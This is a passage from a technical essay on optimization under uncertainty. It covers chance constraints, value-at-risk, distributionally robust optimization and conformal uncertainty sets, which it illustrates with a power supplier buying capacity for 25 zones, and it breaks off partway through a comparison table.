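But the days must be independent, and a week-long heat wave produces seven similar days. Future days must also follow the same distribution as past ones. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example of how a decision can undermine this second assumption. If an operator predicts congestion on a network from past data and reroutes traffic accordingly, the predictions no longer hold. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that change the distribution in this way, and its guarantee applies to scenarios drawn from the distribution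 that a given decision produces. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), engineers who design their test cases instead of drawing them from normal operation get a guarantee about the designed cases. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many requirements at once, with bounds on both individual and joint risk, but still assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution.

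Records can also miss rare events. An event that happens on 0.5% of days has a 32% chance of being absent from 228 independent days of records. This does not contradict the theorem, because a failure that rare fits within the 2% allowance. And if the supplier records only demand, the records will not show a relay fault that cuts supply, however many days they cover.

### A choice between two contracts

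Suppose sellers offer capacity in steps of 50 MW and the supplier allows at most a 2% probability of shortage. As before, it assumes only that demands are independent, symmetric around their forecasts and within their ranges. Buying 1,100 MW might not be enough, because total demand would exceed that amount in 2.2% of cases if each zone were equally likely to draw 30 or 50 MW. A firm contract for 1,150 MW is enough, since total demand exceeds that amount in at most 1.1% of cases. Total demand never exceeds 1,250 MW, so any shortage under this contract is at most 100 MW.

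Another seller offers an interruptible contract for 1,150 MW at a slightly lower price. It is identical to the firm contract except that it delivers nothing in a further 0.5% of cases. The probability of shortage is now at most 1.6%, so this contract also satisfies the chance constraint, and a cost minimizer chooses it however small the saving. In the added cases, the supplier is short of its entire demand, about 1,000 MW, and all 25 zones lose power. The switch adds 5 MW to the expected shortage, which was at most 1.1 MW under the firm contract.

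The margin-consumption argument applies here to the failure allowance. The firm contract left at least 0.9 percentage points of permitted failure unused, and the optimizer uses some of that allowance to get a lower price. Lowering the limit to 1.2% would rule out this interruptible contract but would still allow one that fails completely in 0.05% of cases.

Calafiore and Campi give a more extreme example. A planner minimizes a value that must be at least one million in one case in a million, and at least zero in all the others. The robust solution is one million. If the planner allows any failure probability above one in a million, the best solution is zero. They describe this as a dramatic improvement in performance, which it is in the remaining cases, but the entire reduction comes from leaving the one-in-a-million case unprotected.

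An early critique, *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" compared with stochastic programming with recourse. In a recourse model, the planner pays for corrective action after the uncertain event, so a larger shortage can cost more. If the supplier had to pay for every MW it failed to deliver, a discount of one dollar would not justify the interruptible contract.

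### Basak and Shapiro's investor

In finance, value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with only a stated probability, so a cap on it is a chance constraint. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an optimizing investor responds to such a cap. Their result is the closest formal proof of margin consumption under a risk constraint.

The investor starts with wealth $W(0)$ and trades stocks and a riskless bond until a final date $T$. The aim is to maximize the expected utility of final wealth, $E[u(W(T))]$, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The risk constraint sets a floor $\underline{W}$ and requires

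$$P(W(T) \ge \underline{W}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The market is complete, so the investor can buy any pattern of final wealth across states of the world. The price of a dollar in a given state, per unit of probability, is $\xi(T)$. It is high when the economy does badly, because wealth is then scarce. The budget constraint is $E[\xi(T)W(T)] \le \xi(0)W(0)$.

Without the risk constraint, the investor chooses wealth so that marginal utility is proportional to price, $u'(W) = y\xi$, where the number $y$ makes the plan fit the budget. Writing $I$ for the inverse of $u'$, this gives $W = I(y\xi)$, so wealth falls steadily as states get worse. If the risk constraint binds, the optimal plan becomes

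$$W(T) = \begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi < \xi_1 \quad \text{(good states)} \\ \underline{W} & \text{if } \xi_1 \le \xi < \xi_2 \quad \text{(insured states)} \\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi \ge \xi_2 \quad \text{(uninsured states)} \end{cases}$$

In good states, wealth is already above the floor. In the insured states, the investor pays to raise it to the floor. The cutoff $\xi_2$ is set so that the uninsured states have a total probability of exactly $\alpha$, the most the constraint allows.

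The investor leaves the worst states uninsured because insurance costs most there. Raising wealth to the floor counts equally toward the constraint in any two equally likely states, but in the worse state each dollar costs more and the gap to the floor is wider. Although the investor gains more utility from the added wealth in worse states, the proof shows that the net cost still rises with $\xi$. The choice of uninsured states doesn't depend on the investor's preferences or initial wealth.

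Their main example has logarithmic utility, a one-year horizon, a floor at 90% of initial wealth and $\alpha = 1\%$. About 62% of outcomes are good, 37% are insured and 1% are uninsured. At the cutoff between insured and uninsured outcomes, final wealth drops abruptly from 90% of initial wealth to about 40%. An investor with no risk constraint would have had about 45% there. The constrained investor has less because insuring the middle outcomes costs money, which leaves about 11% less wealth in every good or uninsured outcome.

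Basak and Shapiro also prove that, for a standard family of utility functions and constant market conditions, the constraint never reduces the expected loss in the worst states. In the cases they calculate, it increases that loss by 1% to 10%. The increase is modest, but a regulator would want the loss to fall. Near the final date, an investor whose wealth is close to the cutoff may also hold more stock than an unconstrained investor would, hoping to get back to the floor.

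This result goes further in one respect than the margin-consumption argument, which assumes that the margin adds nothing to the objective. This investor does value wealth in the worst states, and the constraint still leads to less of it. The wealth doesn't fall to zero, because the last dollars are extremely valuable in the model. But the investor foresaw and priced every loss in the model, so the theorem applies to known disasters and not to unmodeled contingencies.

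The effect on markets as a whole is less clear. In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors with value-at-risk limits make falling markets more volatile and rising markets less so. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, changed the assumptions about when investors consume their wealth and found that the limits usually reduce volatility and make severe losses less likely. In some cases, the limits make extreme losses more likely, typically when $\alpha$ is large or investors consume much of their wealth.

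The original model also assumes that prices move continuously. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, added sudden drops in stock prices and let the investor hedge them with options. The three regions remain, but as the premium for bearing jump risk rises, the investor moves closer to full insurance and, before the final date, is better off than an unconstrained investor in more of the bad states. This makes the problem milder, but at the final date the investor still has less in the uninsured states than an unconstrained investor would.

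In their model, a manager who leaves out jumps sets the cutoff $\xi_2$ too low, so the uninsured states have a total probability above $\alpha$, which breaks the risk limit itself. With one of their parameter settings, the manager would leave about 4.5% of outcomes uninsured while believing the figure was 1%.

### Limiting the size of losses

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead of its probability:

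$$E\big[\xi(T)\,\max(\underline{W} - W(T),\, 0)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Under the expected-loss limit, each extra dollar of loss uses up part of the allowance, and more of it in states where wealth is expensive. The investor therefore partly insures against losses in the worst states and ends up with more wealth there than an unconstrained investor. The share of wealth in stocks never exceeds the unconstrained share. With logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, $\alpha = 5\%$ and a loss limit of 1% of initial wealth, losses in the worst states are almost twice as large under the value-at-risk limit as under the expected-loss limit. In other cases the ratio ranges from about 1 to 16, depending partly on how strict each limit is.

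A related measure, conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. For a loss $Z$, Nemirovski and Shapiro write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_{1-\alpha}(Z) = \min_{\tau} \Big( \tau + \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[\max(Z - \tau,\, 0)\big] \Big).$$

The value-at-risk is a value of $\tau$ that achieves the minimum. The second term adds the average amount by which losses in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases exceed it. If the average of the worst 2% of losses is zero or less, the smallest of those losses must also be zero or less. A limit on conditional value-at-risk is therefore a safe approximation of the chance constraint, and it is convex when the original constraint is. It can still be hard to calculate when there are many random inputs.

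For the supplier, let $Z$ be demand minus delivered capacity, so a negative value means spare capacity. Under the firm contract, demand in the worst 2% of cases averages at most 1,140 MW, by the same kind of exponential bound as before. $Z$ therefore averages at most $-10$ MW, and the contract passes. Under the interruptible contract, complete failures make up a quarter of the worst 2%, with an average shortage of 1,000 MW. Even if demand in the other three quarters averaged only 1,000 MW, leaving 150 MW spare, the overall average would be $0.25 \times 1{,}000 - 0.75 \times 150 = 137.5$ MW. The interruptible contract does not pass, so the optimizer can no longer take the discount.

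A limit on the average shortfall in the worst 2% of cases can still allow a disaster if it is rare enough. Suppose each zone is equally likely to draw 30 or 50 MW, and a contract for 1,150 MW fails completely in 0.05% of cases. These failures make up one fortieth of the worst 2% and add 25 MW to the average shortfall. In the rest of the worst 2%, the supplier has about 30 MW spare on average, which is just enough to offset the failures.

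The limit may also have no effect on a decision maker who does not bear the extreme losses. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017) models traders who seek risk once they are losing money, and finds that in many standard markets neither value-at-risk nor expected shortfall limits restrain them. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) attributes the failure of expected shortfall to how it scales. Making a trade with zero expected shortfall a hundred times larger leaves its expected shortfall at zero but makes its rare losses a hundred times larger. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that a limit can work if it applies throughout the trading period and is strict enough relative to the reward for taking risk.

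Even for a supplier that bears its losses, conditional value-at-risk accounts only for failures in the distribution the supplier uses. Suppose its model has no variable for whether a contract delivers. The firm contract and the interruptible contract then have the same distribution of $Z$ and the same conditional value-at-risk, so the optimizer again picks the cheaper one. This can favor unreliable sellers, since a seller that neglects maintenance can often charge less and the model omits the resulting breakdowns.

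Once the supplier adds complete failure to the model with its true probability of 0.5%, the limit rules out the interruptible contract. If the supplier enters 0.05% by mistake, the contract can pass. Distributionally robust optimization addresses this kind of error, where the model includes the event but gives it the wrong probability.

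## Distributionally robust optimization: protection against a wrong probability distribution

Distributionally robust optimization guards against a wrong probability by planning for many probability distributions instead of one. The planner chooses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions and looks for the plan that does best under the worst of them:

$$\min_x \ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \ E_P[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

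Here $\ell(x,\xi)$ is the loss from plan $x$ when the inputs are $\xi$. If the loss is 1 in a shortage and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of a shortage. A planner can therefore also require a chance constraint to hold under every distribution in the set.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the method lies between two older ones. If the ambiguity set contains a single distribution, the planner minimizes expected loss under it. If it contains every distribution on the support, the worst one puts all its probability on the most damaging outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimization over the support.

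### Scarf's inventory problem

Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The supplier has the same problem if it pays $c$ for each MW of capacity and $p$ for each MW of demand it fails to meet. Let total demand $D$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortage is $\max(D-x,0) = \tfrac12(|D-x| + D - x)$, and the average of $|D-x|$ is at most the square root of the average of $(D-x)^2$. Therefore

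$$E[\max(D-x,0)] \le \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(x-\mu)^2} - (x-\mu)\Big).$$

A distribution with just two possible demands, equally far above and below $x$, reaches this bound, so the bound is the exact worst case. Minimizing $cx$ plus $p$ times the bound gives

$$x = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right).$$

If the mean is 1,000 MW, the standard deviation is 30 MW and $p = 10c$, the supplier should buy 1,040 MW. If it knew that demand was normally distributed, it would buy 1,038 MW, so protection against all the other distributions adds only 2 MW. But if $p = 1.5c$, the formula gives 989 MW, which is less than the forecast, and a larger standard deviation would lower it further. Distributional robustness protects the objective, so when the objective penalizes shortages only lightly, the robust plan can have no margin above the forecast.

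### Knowing only the mean and the standard deviation

Scarf's ambiguity set is a moment set. A moment set contains every distribution on the support with certain averages, such as a given mean, or a given mean and covariance matrix.

The supplier's standard deviation of 30 MW comes from 25 independent zones with a standard deviation of 6 MW each. Suppose it allows a 5% probability of shortage. Under a normal distribution it needs 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1,049 MW. To cover every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it needs a bound on the probability that demand exceeds the mean by some amount $t$. For any $u \ge 0$, Markov's inequality applied to $(D-\mu+u)^2$ gives

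$$P(D \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The bound is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting this to 5% gives $t = \sigma\sqrt{0.95/0.05} \approx 131$, so the supplier needs about 1,131 MW.

Under the worst-case distribution, demand is 993 MW on 95% of days and 1,131 MW on the rest. A sum of 25 independent demands would be distributed very differently. Kuhn and colleagues note that moment sets always include implausible distributions, some of which the planner could exclude with enough data. The price of robustness is 13.1% of nominal cost, compared with 4.9% if the supplier assumes a normal distribution.

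This plan protects against any shape of distribution but not against a wrong standard deviation. If a heat wave makes demand in all the zones rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is 150 MW, and the margin of 131 MW is less than one standard deviation. With a normal distribution, demand would exceed 1,131 MW about 19% of the time. If the supplier had put 150 MW into its moment set, the worst case would have required 1,250 MW, the same plan as Soyster's box. This is the most that 25 zones can draw if each stays between 30 and 50 MW.

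In 2010, Delage and Ye proposed a moment set that allows for errors in the estimated mean and covariances. The variances can exceed their estimates by up to a factor $\gamma$, which the planner can choose based on the amount of data. The planner would need $\gamma = 25$ to cover the heat wave, but a long record without heat waves would suggest a value close to 1.

### Divergence balls

Moment sets use very little of the data. The main alternative is to include every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. This is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of $N$ past records a probability of $1/N$. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

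$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P) = \sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)},$$

where $\hat P$ is the reference distribution. The ambiguity set contains every $P$ with a divergence of at most $r$.

Such a ball can correct the supplier's error about the contract. If the reference distribution gives complete failure a probability of 0.05%, raising that to 0.5% and scaling down the other probabilities proportionally produces a divergence of about 0.007, so a ball of radius 0.01 includes the new distribution. If the supplier's limit on conditional value-at-risk has to hold for every distribution in the ball, the limit rules out the interruptible contract.

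For a chance constraint, the ball has the same effect as a stricter limit under the reference distribution, a result that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Hu and Hong. With a radius of 0.01, distributions in the ball can raise a shortage probability from 2.5% to as much as 5%. The supplier therefore has to keep the probability to 2.5% under its reference distribution. If that distribution is normal, the supplier buys 1,059 MW instead of 1,049 MW.

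However, if the reference distribution gives an outcome zero probability and $P$ does not, the divergence is infinite, so no radius is large enough to include $P$. If an event is missing from the supplier's records, every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around those records gives it zero probability.

Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence makes the problem less severe. The set of all $P$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P) \le r$ allows up to $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to go to unseen outcomes, which is about 1% for $r = 0.01$. Sets based on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, also allow some probability to go to unseen outcomes. But many studies explicitly exclude outcomes that have zero probability under the reference distribution, to make the optimization problem easier to solve.

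### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping a pile of sand. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability goes from each old outcome $\hat\xi$ to each new outcome $\xi$, and the distance is the average movement under the cheapest plan:

$$W(P,\hat P) = \min_{\pi} \ E_\pi\big[\,\|\xi - \hat\xi\|\,\big].$$

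If the uncertain input is total demand, the distance is in MW. Moving 2.5% of the probability by 200 MW gives a distance of $0.025 \times 200 = 5$ MW. A ball with a radius of 5 MW therefore allows a 2.5% chance of an extra 200 MW of demand, even if the supplier has never recorded such a day. Moving 1% of the probability by 500 MW also gives a distance of 5 MW, but a support that ends at 1,250 MW excludes the resulting demand.

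With a normal reference distribution, demand in the highest 5% of cases averages about 1,062 MW. A movement of 5 MW, averaged over all cases, can raise that figure by $5/0.05 = 100$ MW, so the supplier must buy 1,162 MW to keep the probability of shortage at or below 5% under every distribution in the ball.

The same ball can leave the supplier's plan unchanged if the supplier minimizes expected cost. Moving demand by 1 MW changes the shortage by at most 1 MW, so the average shortage can rise by at most 5 MW. If demand has no upper limit, the worst case comes arbitrarily close to this bound for every plan. The ball then adds $5p$ to the cost of each plan, so their ranking does not change. With $p = 10c$, the supplier still buys 1,038 MW, whatever the radius.

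Wasserstein balls can also protect incidentally by making a plan more diversified. For many measures of portfolio risk, the worst case over the ball equals the risk under the reference distribution plus a term proportional to the radius. With ordinary Euclidean distance, this term depends on $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, where $w_i$ is the share of money in asset $i$. The term is smallest when all shares are equal. Kuhn and colleagues report that dividing the money equally among all the assets becomes optimal as the radius grows without limit.

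Bertsimas and Sim saw the opposite when they raised the uncertainty budget, as their portfolio of 150 stocks shrank to a single stock. Dividing the money equally would limit the loss from one company's bankruptcy to 1/150 of the total, even though nobody modeled bankruptcy. This protection comes from measuring the distance between distributions in a way that treats all stocks alike. If the planner instead gave more weight to changes in the returns of stocks that had been stable in the past, the robust portfolio would hold more of those stocks.

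### What the data guarantee

Suppose the planner builds the ambiguity set from data so that it contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\eta$. Then, with at least that probability, the true expected loss of every plan is no higher than its worst-case expected loss over the set. This holds because, when the set contains the true distribution, that distribution is one of those over which the worst case is taken.

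The guarantee covers all plans at once, so it applies to the plan that the optimizer selects. This matters because a plan that looks best on past data tends to do worse on new data, even when both come from the same source. It looked best partly because it happened to suit the errors in the sample.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, gave a formula for a large enough radius. With $N$ records of $d$ inputs, it is

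$$r_N = K \Big[\frac{a + \log(1/\eta)}{N}\Big]^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

once $N$ is large enough, where $a$ and $K$ do not depend on $N$ or $\eta$. The expression is slightly different for $d = 2$. If the supplier models only total demand, it needs four times as much data to halve the radius. If it models the 25 zones separately, it needs $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as much. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the records cannot provide this guarantee when the true distribution is continuous. It contains only distributions concentrated on the recorded values, whereas a continuous distribution gives each of those values zero probability.

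Like the scenario method's guarantee, this one requires the records to be independent draws from the distribution that future days will follow. It also requires very large values to be rare enough.

In practice, the formula gives a larger radius than the supplier needs. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests plans on records held back from the calculation, or by resampling the records. If the records don't include the disaster that would justify a larger radius, a smaller one will usually do well in such a test.

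### More data, less cover

The formula's radius shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, and the plan approaches the one that is best for the true distribution. Shrinking the radius makes sense for events whose causes were present throughout the records. An event with a daily probability of 0.5% can easily be absent from 228 independent days, but has only a 1% chance of being absent from 912 days.

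But years of demand data do not help the supplier estimate the chance that an engineer set a relay wrongly last week. Suppose it collects four times as many records and halves its radius from 5 to 2.5 MW, so the capacity it needs falls from 1,162 to 1,112 MW. If plants supplying 200 MW then disconnect when demand is 1,000 MW, the shortage is 88 MW instead of 38 MW, although the fault is no less likely.

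The moment set keeps more of its margin. Even if the supplier knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, it would still need 1,131 MW, which is 82 MW more than under the normal distribution. Kuhn and colleagues call the statistical guarantees of moment sets relatively weak because this gap never closes, however much demand data the supplier collects. The extra 82 MW is useful for unmodeled contingencies, but a cost-conscious planner would have a good statistical reason to remove it by switching to a set that makes better use of the data.

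### The support

The table compares plans that each allow a 5% probability of shortage. The reference distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 30 MW.

| Plan | Zone 7 draws 90 MW, the others 40 MW | All 25 zones draw 50 MW | Plants supplying 200 MW disconnect, demand as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution (1,049 MW) | 1 short | 201 short | 151 short |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, radius 0.01 (1,059 MW) | 9 spare | 191 short | 141 short |
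| Moment set (1,131 MW) | 81 spare | 119 short | 69 short |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 5 MW (1,162 MW) | 112 spare | 88 short | 38 short |

The ambiguity sets in this table add capacity and reduce every shortage, although larger sets do not always produce larger margins, as the expected-cost example showed. None of the plans helps if zone 12 loses its only line.

In the second column, every zone stays within its range, so the outcome lies in the support. The plans still fall short because they allow for such high demand only with a small probability. If a heat wave makes the zones move together and total demand is still normally distributed, the true distribution is about 96 MW from the reference distribution in Wasserstein distance, far outside a radius of 5 MW.

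A larger radius would help with dependence, but it would not extend the support. Kuhn and colleagues define every ambiguity set as a family of distributions on a closed set of outcomes, and an average over those outcomes cannot be worse than the worst of them. If the support limits each zone to between 30 and 50 MW, no ambiguity set can require more than 1,250 MW. The supplier could have found that figure by robust optimization, without any probabilities. Distributionally robust optimization therefore lets the supplier choose less than full protection over the support, but it does not add protection against events outside it.

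The supplier can remove the upper limit on demand, at least if its loss does not grow too quickly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the loss does grow too quickly. The reference distribution puts all its probability at zero, and the loss is the square of the input. Moving a probability of $r/\rho$ by a distance $\rho$ uses a radius of $r$ and adds $r\rho$ to the expected loss. Because $\rho$ has no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for any positive radius.

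Removing the limit also adds no inputs. The model still has no variable for whether a contract delivers, so the firm and interruptible contracts have the same loss under every distribution in every ambiguity set.

### Ambiguity sets proposed in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers deal with which ambiguity set to use. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the field optimizes robustness without measuring it. They propose worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises as the ambiguity set starts to grow. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the worst-case expected cost of a plan with a set of size $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity is

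$$S = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{V(\varepsilon) - V(0)}{g(\varepsilon)},$$

where $g(\varepsilon)$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for smooth divergences such as Kullback–Leibler and $\varepsilon$ for the other sets they study. For small sets, distributionally robust optimization is approximately the same as minimizing expected cost plus $g(\varepsilon)$ times $S$. With a smooth divergence, $S$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. With total variation, it is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost.

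This helps a planner choose between measures. Suppose the interruptible contract has a 0.5% probability of failing completely, which would cause a shortage of 1,000 MW, but the supplier enters 0.05%. The standard deviation of the shortage then appears to be 22 MW instead of 71 MW. The range is 1,000 MW in both cases, so a measure based on total variation would reveal the danger despite the wrong probability. It would show no danger if the supplier had left contract failure out of the model. Gotoh and colleagues also use the measure to redesign the system. In an inventory problem, they add contracts for returning stock, which directly reduce the sensitivity and improve its trade-off with expected cost.

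Contamination sets come closer to the idea that anything might happen. They contain every distribution of the form $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$, where $P$ is the reference distribution and $R$ can be anything on the support. One can read $\varepsilon$ as the probability that the planner's information is unreliable. The worst-case expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E_P[\ell] + \varepsilon \max_{\xi} \ell(x,\xi).$$

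With $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and a 5% limit on the probability of shortage, the supplier has to keep that probability, calculated under $P$, at or below about 3.1%, which takes 1,056 MW. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% or more, the contamination alone can raise the probability of shortage to the limit or above it, so the supplier has to cover the entire support, which takes 1,250 MW. In that case, no finite amount is enough if demand has no upper limit.

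Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, keep the worst case finite by confining the contamination to a bounded region that contains most of the true distribution. They use one part of the data to choose the region's shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and the rest to set its size. They assume a bound on a moment of the distribution outside the region. If they use $m$ records to set the size, the largest share of the distribution they can certify as inside the region with confidence $1-\delta$ is $1-\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, which is 89% for 228 daily records and 99% confidence.

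In their tests, which included house prices in a different area, their method did better on new data than standard ambiguity sets. It also makes contamination usable when losses have no upper limit. But ordinary records determine the region in which "anything" can happen. Beyond that region, the protection depends on an assumption about rare extremes, which is the hardest kind to check with such records.

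Other designs remove distributions that seem irrelevant. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the support into regions and sets a separate limit on how far probability from each region can move. Papagoudis and Boskos reason that, with enough data, sampling errors should spread over the regions instead of concentrating in one.

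If the supplier splits its 5 MW in proportion to probability, the 5% of cases with the highest demand get 0.25 MW and the rest get 4.75 MW. The highest demands can then no longer rise by 100 MW on average, and the capacity needed falls from 1,162 to about 1,148 MW. This saving is reasonable if sampling error is the only concern, but it also removes 14 MW of incidental protection. Papagoudis and Boskos leave analytical finite-sample guarantees for later work.

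*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses data held back from training to reshape the ambiguity set and shrink it toward the true distribution. If a hazard does not appear in those data, they provide no basis for keeping the set large enough to protect against it.

Two papers try to cover outcomes that the reference distribution excludes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) criticizes divergence balls for staying within the reference distribution's support, although not every divergence has this restriction. It also criticizes Wasserstein balls for including many distributions that are inconsistent with the reference. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) likewise aims to include distributions that extend beyond the reference distribution's support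 but remain realistic and consistent with it.

These two requirements conflict when the hazard is unlike anything in the data, since a filter for realism may reject it for being so different. Even without a filter, a generative model only produces new values of the variables it was trained on. A model trained on demand in 25 zones might produce a day with higher demand than any on record, but it cannot produce a day on which a relay disconnects 200 MW of plants, because the data don't include the plants' output.

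## Choosing the uncertainty set

The supplier chose its budget of 15, its range of 10 MW around each forecast and its Wasserstein radius of 5 MW, but the theorems also hold for other numbers. Critics can therefore object that robust methods only move the problem from choosing the plan to choosing the set. The strength of this objection depends on how planners choose their sets, and on whether the pressure to save money also affects that choice.

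### From expert ranges to conformal sets

The oldest way to choose a set is to ask people who know the system for the lowest and highest plausible values of each input. An engineer may know that a data center has applied for a connection in zone 7, which would not appear in records of past demand.

A planner can also choose the budget $\Gamma$ from a target probability of failure. Setting Bertsimas and Sim's bound $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$ equal to a target $\varepsilon$ gives $\Gamma = \sqrt{2n\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. To fail at most 0.1% of the time, the supplier needs a budget of 19 and has to buy 1,190 MW. The calculation still assumes that the zones are independent.

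Statistical tests make the uncertainty set depend more on the data. The planner tests whether the records would be surprising under an assumed distribution, and includes every distribution that the test does not reject. Suppose a contract has delivered on all of 228 independent days. A test at the 5% level does not reject a daily failure probability of 1%, because a contract with that probability would deliver on all 228 days about 10% of the time. The highest failure probability that the test does not reject is about 1.3%. A set built this way can guard against an event that has never happened, but only if the planner thought to test for it.

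Conformal prediction calibrates the set on records not used to design it. The planner first fixes a score for how unusual a day is, such as the largest deviation from forecast in any zone. To cover 98% of new days, a supplier with 228 records uses the 225th smallest score as the cutoff, and its set contains every pattern of demand that scores no higher. If the 228 days and the next day are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the next day is equally likely to take any of the 229 places in the ranking, as in the scenario method. The set therefore contains the next day with probability at least 225/229, or about 98.3%.

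This is an average over all days, so a set that covers every mild day but only 80% of the hottest tenth of days still covers 98% of days.

### Learning the shape of the set

The conformal guarantee holds for any score fixed in advance, and different scores give sets of different shapes. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) choose the shape that gives the resulting decision the lowest objective value. They mainly want to avoid sets that are too large, and point out that in power planning an overly conservative set can lead to unnecessary investment that customers pay for.

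Let $x$ be what the planner knows beforehand and $y$ the outcome. The method has six steps.

1. Fit a forecasting model $\hat f$ on training data, and compute the forecast error $\epsilon = y - \hat f(x)$ for each of the remaining records.
2. Describe the set by $K$ flat sides. An outcome's score is $s = \max_k (w_k^\top \epsilon + b_k)$, and the set contains every outcome with a score of at most $r$. The numbers $w_k$ and $b_k$ determine the shape, and $r$ determines the size.
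3. For a trial shape, calculate $r$ from $n$ learning records by the conformal rule. If $\alpha$ is the share of cases the set may miss, $r$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score.
4. Find the robust plan for that set and its worst-case cost, averaged over the learning records. Adjust the shape to make this average as low as possible.
5. Keep the shape but discard $r$. Calculate a new $r$ from $m$ fresh records that the earlier steps did not use.
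6. Solve the robust problem with the recalibrated set.

Without the fresh records, the guarantee can fail. The search tends to pick shapes that happen to fit tightly around the learning records, so the original $r$ tends to be too small for new cases. Chen, Zhou and Zhu prove that the possible loss of coverage is limited by how strongly the learned shape depends on individual records. Once the shape is fixed, the fresh records and the next case are exchangeable, so the ranking argument applies again and the set covers the next case with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever shape the search produced.

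They tested the method on three simulated tasks and on data about the heating and cooling loads of buildings, where the decision is how to divide a fixed budget between controlling heating and controlling cooling. The target was 90% coverage. Recalibration made little difference on the building data, where the set covered 90.0% of new cases with it and 89.4% without it. In a simulation with four uncertain outcomes instead of two, coverage without recalibration fell below the target.

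### What tuning for cost removes

In the learning step, an optimizer chooses the uncertainty set, so the argument that optimization consumes margin may apply to the set too. The set must cover a stated share of cases, but that requirement doesn't stop the optimizer from removing width that the coverage doesn't need and that makes the plan more expensive.

Suppose demand in each of the supplier's 25 zones is independent and uniform between 30 and 50 MW, and the set has to cover 98% of days. A box must contain almost the full range of every zone, because all 25 demands have to lie inside it at once, so the robust plan buys almost 1,250 MW. If the supplier instead chooses the shape to reduce cost, it gets the set of all demand patterns that total at most 1,060 MW, which also covers 98% of days.

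No set that covers at least 98% of days leads to a cheaper plan. The robust plan has enough capacity for every day in the set, so it has enough for at least 98% of days. The smallest capacity that achieves this is 1,060 MW, which is what the exact 2% chance constraint requires.

Tuning has therefore removed 190 MW without changing the coverage. The box contained 98% of days, but its plan worked on practically all days. The tuned set's plan lacks this extra protection. If plants supplying 200 MW disconnect when demand matches the forecast, the box plan has about 50 MW to spare and the tuned plan is 140 MW short.

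The tuned set extends beyond the box in some directions. If zone 7 draws 90 MW and the others 40 MW, the total is 1,050 MW, which is inside the tuned set and outside the box. Chen, Zhou and Zhu found a similar shift on the building data. Their learned set had a larger area than a conformal box (1.15 against 0.87) but led to a lower worst-case cost, because the optimizer had narrowed the set where width raised that cost a lot and widened it where width raised it little. The widening adds little protection, since width has little effect on the cost when the plan hardly has to change to cover it.

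The table compares the learned set with the conformal box on all four tasks. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight, averaged over new cases.

| Task | Worst-case cost, box | Worst-case cost, learned set | Regret, box | Regret, learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear cost | 0.148 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Simulated, quadratic cost | 0.224 | 0.137 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
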